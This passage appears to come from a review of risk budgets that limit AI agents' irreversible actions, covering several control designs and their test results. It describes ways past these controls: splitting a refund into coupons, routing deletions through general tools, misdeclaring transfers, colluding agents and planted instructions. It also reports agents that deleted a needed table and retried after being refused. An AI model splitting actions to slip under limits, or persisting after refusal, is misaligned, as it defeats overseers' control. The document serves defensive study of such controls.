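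The count can also hide large differences in harm. Google's *Embracing Risk* compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers fix the second fault, even though it might affect far fewer requests. An error budget works best for frequent, minor failures of roughly equal importance.

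### False precision and permission to harm

A figure such as "0.1% per deletion" may be a guess rather than a measurement. To be 95% confident that the chance of harm is no higher than 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 independent deletions without harm. Few companies have that much evidence about a rare action, and a new model or a change in instructions may make old records irrelevant. Chemingui and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where estimates of rare events are unstable partly because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. Banerjee and Raju's guarantees depend on calibrated estimates, which means, for example, that events with an estimated probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time.

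People can also come to treat a risk budget as permission to cause harm. Google treats its availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", because making a service more reliable than necessary takes time away from new features. That is reasonable for failed page loads, but a hospital that sets a 1% limit on the chance of leaking patients' records shouldn't treat that 1% as an amount to use up.

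A company accepts some risk whenever it lets an agent delete files, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Writing down an estimate lets other people challenge it and makes the total visible when many small risks add up. The company can avoid false precision by estimating a range. If it believes the chance of harm is between 0.01% and 1% per deletion, it should count 1% for each. A 10% budget then allows ten deletions, while counting 0.01% for each would allow 1,000.

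The company should apply the risk budget only to actions that are already allowed, so that the budget doesn't become permission to harm. Banerjee and Raju likewise require an organisation to check that the intended use is permitted, including by law, before it sets a risk budget. Each risky action still needs a good reason, and it isn't wasteful to leave the budget unused.

These replies are fairly convincing for frequent, similar actions with limited possible losses. They are much weaker for a rare action that could cause enormous harm, because there may be no evidence for even a rough upper estimate. In that case, the company should forbid the action or have a person decide each time.

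## Risk budgets applied to agents' actions

To enforce a risk budget, a runtime needs a risk score for each action and a rule for which scores to add together. Recent proposals differ mainly on these two points. The table shows four proposals, from simplest to most complex.

| Design | Who sets the price | What the runtime adds up | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per action | The operator, using tests with an independent checker | Nothing | The runtime rejects the action and alerts a person |
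| Running sum | Developers score each tool, and a commander sets the budget | Irreversibility scores | The agent pauses until a person authorises more |
| Priced actions | A contract fixed before the run | Charges within one task or customer relationship | The runtime substitutes a safer action or asks a person |
| Fleet account | A pricing service that the agents can't influence | Charges for all of an organisation's agents | The runtime refuses, unless someone approves a separate exception |

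### A limit on each action

The simplest method comes from Bilal and colleagues' survey of agents that run computer networks. Before an agent changes anything, the runtime estimates the probability that the change will break a rule, such as one that keeps two parts of the network apart. If the estimate is above a fixed limit, say 0.1%, the runtime rejects the change, suggests safer alternatives and alerts a person.

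The survey lists this limit next to budgets for tool calls, tokens and time. It isn't a budget in the same sense, because the runtime never adds up the probabilities. After 500 independent changes, each with a 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 39%, although every change was within the limit.

Bilal and colleagues also propose a risk score for each change:

a × potential impact + b × novelty + c × (1 − test coverage).

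Suppose the weights a, b and c are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the runtime rejects any change that scores above 0.1. A change to 40 of a company's 100 routers, with a novelty of 0.1 and tests that cover 90% of it, scores 0.25, so the runtime rejects it. If the agent splits the work into 20 changes of two routers each, every change scores 0.06 and passes.

Changing two routers at a time can be safer if someone checks the network after each step, and the survey requires staged changes. But you can't tell from the score alone whether an agent is carrying out a careful rollout or trying to get around the limit. Bilal and colleagues offer both rules as templates that still need calibration.

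### A running sum of irreversibility

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a cumulative limit for military agents. Every tool call has a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. Developers build these scores into the tools, and the agency that buys the system verifies them.

The commander sets the mission's budget and decides whether to refill it, whereas Du and colleagues' RATION derives its thresholds from records of similar tasks. When the sum of the scores reaches the budget, the agent has to pause until a person authorises it to continue. The agent also has to show its planned actions and their projected total, so that the commander can step in before the budget runs out.

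A group of agents also has a collective budget. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5.0, but their collective budget is only 25.0. If every drone used 3.5, the group would use 28 and exceed its budget, even though each drone would have 30% of its own left.

Capping each action's score at 1 is a weak point. A budget of 5.0 allows five completely irreversible actions before the first pause, so permissions would have to rule out the worst ones. The number of people or systems affected is supposed to influence the score, but if one action already scores 0.5, an action a thousand times worse can score at most twice as much.

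The rule also counts only actions the agent has already taken, so an agent at 4.9 could take one more action with a score of 1 and pause at 5.9. Reserving each action's score before the agent acts would prevent this.

Attackers could exploit the pause. Sahoo warns of "denial-of-governance", in which an opponent feeds the system false data so that it restricts its own agents. In Sahoo's example, a written scenario, falsified sensor readings lead a drone to use up part of its budget watching a target that isn't there. Sahoo acknowledges that the measurements behind the example still need calibration.

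### A price and a substitute for each action

An irreversibility score doesn't tell a company how much money it could lose. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, treats every action with outside effects as something to insure. The runtime goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a refund of $500. It has no password for the refund system, so it can't act alone.
2. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, puts the proposal into a standard form and assigns it to one of seven classes.
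3. The code estimates how much more the company could lose from this action than from a safe substitute, and adds a margin. The result is the charge.
4. If the charge fits in the remaining budget, the runtime reserves it and issues a permission for this action alone. Otherwise it carries out the substitute or asks a person.
5. Just before the action, the runtime checks that the relevant data haven't changed since step 3. If they have, the permission is void.

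| Class | Example | Safe substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looking up an order | None needed, no charge |
| Adding | Adding a row to a table | None needed, no charge |
| Small payment | A $50 coupon | None needed, no charge |
| Changing | Editing an address | Record the change without making it |
| Destroying | Deleting a table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | A $500 refund | Draft it for a person to approve |
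| Outside commitment | Emailing a customer | Pass it to a person |

The runtime keeps the whole charge even if nothing goes wrong.

The union bound also gives the charges a statistical guarantee. If the chances that each charge is too low add up to at most 5%, total losses stay within total charges with a probability of at least 95%. If that 5% is split equally among 100 actions, each charge must cover the loss in 99.95% of cases. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 comparable actions with no loss above the charge.

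*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a companion paper on the mathematics, adds that the runtime can't simply recalculate expected shortfall at every step. It needs a risk measure that is consistent over time, so that if a plan would be acceptable tomorrow whatever happens in between, it is also acceptable today.

### Results of the priced design

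Chen tested the design on a simulator with five customer-service requests, among them an ordinary return and a suspicious refund. The simulator also counts a wrongly refused refund as a loss, because otherwise a runtime that blocked everything would score best. "Authority released" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that the runtime allowed, with more serious actions given more weight.

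| Rule | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed limit per action | 75% | $287 |
| Risk budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Risk budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Risk budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

With a budget of 700, the agent had about as much freedom as under the fixed limit but caused half the loss. That is a good result, though it comes from five scripted cases with invented losses.

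Risk budgets did less well in the database tests, because a budget large enough to cover a deletion permits it whether or not the deletion is a good idea. Chen recorded 360 runs in which agents did maintenance work such as clearing out old data, and replayed them under different budgets. With a budget of 6,250, no agent destroyed anything important, and the average loss was $227. With 6,500, agents carried out the destructive action in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947, about 88% of the loss with no limit.

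A live test with three models produced the same pattern. In one task, the agent had to remove a database table that looked unused but wasn't. In the other, it had to delete outdated rows. With a budget of 500, the runtime prevented the loss in all 30 runs. But the charge for deleting the table was about 6,400, so a budget of 500 amounted to a ban. With a budget of 6,500, the two GPT models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The agents kept trying after the first refusal, making between 1.0 and 2.4 further proposals that carried a charge, depending on the model and the task.

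Budgets also don't transfer from one kind of work to another. Releasing half of the agent's authority required a budget of 289 in the refund simulator but 6,457 in the database.

### Ten coupons in place of one refund

A splitting attack breaks one large action into pieces that are each too small to trigger a limit. Under Chen's original rules, a $500 refund counted as 675 against the risk budget, so a runtime with a budget of 500 refused it. But ten $50 coupons each counted as a small payment that used none of the budget, and the customer received the same $500.

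The improved version adds up everything paid to one customer by one merchant within a period. For a total of E dollars above $50, the charge is

1.5 × (E − 50).

Ten coupons now use 1.5 × 450 = 675 of the budget, the same as the refund. But the runtime could still pay the coupons one by one until the budget ran out. The first would use none of the budget and each later one would use 75, so it would pay seven coupons, or $350. Chen therefore has the runtime calculate the charge for the whole bundle before it pays any part of it. This works only if the runtime can identify in advance that the ten requests belong together.

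Sending a risky command through a general-purpose tool can also hide its risk. When an agent sent a command to delete a table this way, the original rules deducted 230 from the risk budget instead of 1,000. The improved version checks the command itself, but Chen tested this on only a few database commands.

### Adding up the worst cases within one task

Chen estimates the risk of each action separately, but an early step can make a later one more dangerous, for instance when an agent reads a hostile web page and then sends an email. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases each estimate on everything the agent has done so far. Before a step, the system generates several possible outcomes, scores the harm in each and takes an average that gives the worst outcomes the most weight. It then compares this average with what remains of a single risk budget for the whole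 task.

With the Llama 3 70B model, the method reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 45.5% to 14%. Direct attacks still succeeded 43.5% of the time, down from 87.75%. The risk scores come partly from another language model, so they are less predictable than scores that ordinary code calculates.

### When every agent stays within its limit

A budget for one task can't prevent a loss that several agents cause together. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company in which five service agents could each give an unhappy customer a credit. Each agent had its own approval limit, and the company capped credits at $40 per customer. The agents could look up the policy and earlier payments, yet the credits exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, more than one agent contributed.

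*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) tested a rule that checks each agent separately. The rule approved exactly two money transfers for each agent before refusing one, so five agents got ten. The paper presents this as reassuring because an attacker who wants more transfers needs proportionally more agents. But a company that already runs 1,000 agents would allow 2,000 transfers.

A larger fleet doesn't average these risks out if the agents share a weakness. When agents make mistakes independently, the loss per agent becomes more predictable as the fleet grows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this doesn't hold for agents that run on the same model, because an attack that works on one works on all of them. The worst-case loss therefore stays above the expected loss no matter how many agents there are.

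### One account for a fleet of agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a single account for all of an organisation's agents. In the main example, 50 purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates at most $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a trading day. The agents normally buy at different times, but when a supplier announces a price rise, it makes sense for all of them to buy at once. Fifty orders at the limit would total $2.5 million, and each would pass its individual check.

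Suppose one of these agents wants to place an order for $40,000. The shared account works like this:

1. **Identify the action.** The runtime works out what kind of action this is from the tool, the address it contacts and the format of the request. It ignores any label the agent supplies. If it can't identify the action, it applies the highest price that could fit.
2. **Set the charge.** A pricing service estimates how much the company would still lose after cancelling, returning or otherwise recovering what it can. The charge is a high percentile of that loss, a form of value at risk. In the example, the company recovers 75% on average, but in 5% of cases it loses more than 52% of the order's value. The charge is therefore 0.52 × $40,000 = $20,800.
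3. **Reserve it three times.** The runtime checks the budgets of the agent, of its workflow (the group of agents working on the same job) and of the whole organisation. If the charge fits in all three, it reserves the amount in all three at the same moment. Otherwise it refuses the order.
4. **Confirm or release.** If the order goes through, the charge stays in the accounts until the budget refills, in this case the next day. If the agent cancels the order, the runtime releases the charge.

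Step 4 releases the charge because a cancelled order can no longer lose money, not because the order happened to avoid a loss. Twelve orders of $40,000 use up $249,600 of the budget, and the runtime rejects the thirteenth.

As the budget runs low, the runtime becomes stricter. It can base charges on a higher percentile, drop unused reservations, or group requests for human review. At the strictest level, it blocks all actions with outside effects.

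An authorized person can still approve the thirteenth order. The runtime then records the order's charge in a separate exception account and leaves the ordinary budget at $250,000, so the records show which risks someone chose to take.

### The purchasing simulation

Mohammadi simulated this company over 1,000 time steps. During 50 of them, a market alert made each agent a hundred times more likely to propose an order. That implies about 125 orders during the alert and 24 in the rest of the run. The median order was about $15,000. The table shows the average unrecovered loss as a multiple of the $250,000 tolerance.

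| Agents | Individual limits only | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With 50 agents and individual limits, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs and lost about $600,000 on average. With the shared budget, it never exceeded its tolerance in 300 runs, so the true rate is probably below 1.3%.

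The figure of 48 follows from proportion, because 1,000 agents place twenty times as many orders as 50 agents while the tolerance stays the same. The result for 50 agents is more informative, since a company with 1,000 would probably have raised its tolerance or lowered the individual limits long before reaching that size.

Lower individual limits are a poor remedy, though. Splitting the $250,000 equally would give each of the 50 agents $5,000 of charges, enough for an order of about $9,600. That is less than the median order, so most ordinary purchases would fail. Dividing a token budget equally causes the same problem.

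The shared budget leaves a wide margin because the charge for an order is 52% of its value, while the average loss is 25% of its value. When the charges use up the budget, actual losses are about 0.25 / 0.52 = 48% of the budget.

### Circuit breakers and stolen money

A circuit breaker is a simpler alternative that stops the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. In the simulation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when they were reported to the circuit breaker immediately. With a 50-step delay, they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, barely better than with individual limits. By the time the losses were reported, the alert was over and the agents had placed their orders. In practice, a company may not know for weeks how much of an order it can recover, so a long delay is more realistic.

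The shared budget also limits losses fairly well when attackers split a large transfer into smaller ones. In one test, colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the individual limit. Individual limits let the full amount through, which brought losses to 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let $459,000 through no matter how finely the attackers divided the transfer, because the charge depends on the value at risk and not on the number of payments. Also limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

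That is still a large theft. The charges for $459,000 of transfers also come to about $239,000, which leaves almost none of the budget for honest agents.

### The cost to useful work

The shared budget allowed all routine orders before the market alert but only 14% of them during it. Some of the refused orders would have been good purchases, since the price was about to rise. Once the budget ran out, routine orders also had to wait until it refilled.

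A larger budget reduces these refusals but weakens the protection. With a budget of twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. A budget of half the tolerance still allowed 93% of routine orders, so a cautious company might accept it.

Separate budgets for each workflow helped more. When one faulty workflow was using up the shared account, capping that workflow at 60% of the total raised the share of work that a non-faulty workflow could complete from 48% to 89%.

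When an approver could authorise up to 50 actions per period as exceptions, 93% of orders after the alert went ahead, which added $75,000 in approved risk. The simulation doesn't count approved losses as overdraws, and it leaves out approval fatigue, which 50 requests a day could easily cause.

### When the prices are wrong

All of these results depend on correct charges. Mohammadi also tested what happens when they aren't.

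| What goes wrong | Runs in which losses exceed the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Charges are half their true value | 32% |
| Attackers pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| A shared cause lowers average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the runtime raises its prices five steps into the alert | 39% |

Charges that are too low are more dangerous than charges that are too high, because nobody notices them until losses occur. With charges at four times their true value, agents could complete only 5% of the proposed purchases by value, but a company would quickly notice and correct this, so it is safer to start with high charges and lower them as evidence comes in.

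Misdeclared transfers let attackers move $1.0 million. The runtime is supposed to prevent this by identifying each action itself, but it can do so only if its register of tools is correct. An error in the register has the same effect as a false declaration by the agent.

Losses with a shared cause are the hardest problem. When everyone tries to cancel orders with the same supplier, the supplier may refuse most of the cancellations. If the company recovers only 25% on average, a $40,000 order loses $30,000, well above its charge of $20,800. Twelve such orders lose $360,000 while the account still shows $249,600. Adding up the charges works for independent orders, where good outcomes offset the few unusually bad ones, but not for orders that all turn out badly together.

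Raising prices during the alert helps only if the runtime reacts almost at once. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten steps, the higher prices made no difference. An operator could instead decide in advance which actions are likely to share a cause and charge more for each additional one. Mohammadi describes this as an open problem.

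A budget that accurately weighs the risk of each purchase lets agents complete more business than a cruder limit does. When some purchases were refundable and others weren't, agents completed 1.8 times as much business by value under the shared budget as under a cap that counted every purchase in full. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types of purchase became more alike.

The simulation calculates prices and losses from the same formulas, so the shared budget was likely to hold whenever the prices were right. A real company would have to estimate both. The design guarantees only that the recorded charges stay within the budget. Nobody has shown that a deployed system keeps real losses within such a budget, and this one seems to have no published replication or live use so far.

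### Whether agents really act together

The simulation assumes that many agents respond to the same event in the same way. To check this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests, τ-bench (which simulates customer service) and AgentDojo (which plants hostile instructions in material that agents read). About 22% of the agents' tool calls had outside effects, such as paying, deleting or sending something.

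In τ-bench, the task largely determined which of these actions an agent took, and separate runs of the same task agreed far more often than they would by chance. This is expected, since agents given the same request should usually do the same thing.

The AgentDojo result is stronger because the agents were working on different tasks when they came across the same planted instruction. Across 35 such instructions, each with at least 20 runs, an instruction led to the same outside effect in 84% of its runs on average, and never in fewer than 48%. One poisoned document could therefore lead much of a fleet to take the same action at once.

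This supports the assumption for attacks better than for market news, where agents with different product lines and stock levels may have good reasons to act differently. The recordings also contain no financial losses, so they can't show how much less a company recovers when many of its agents act at once.
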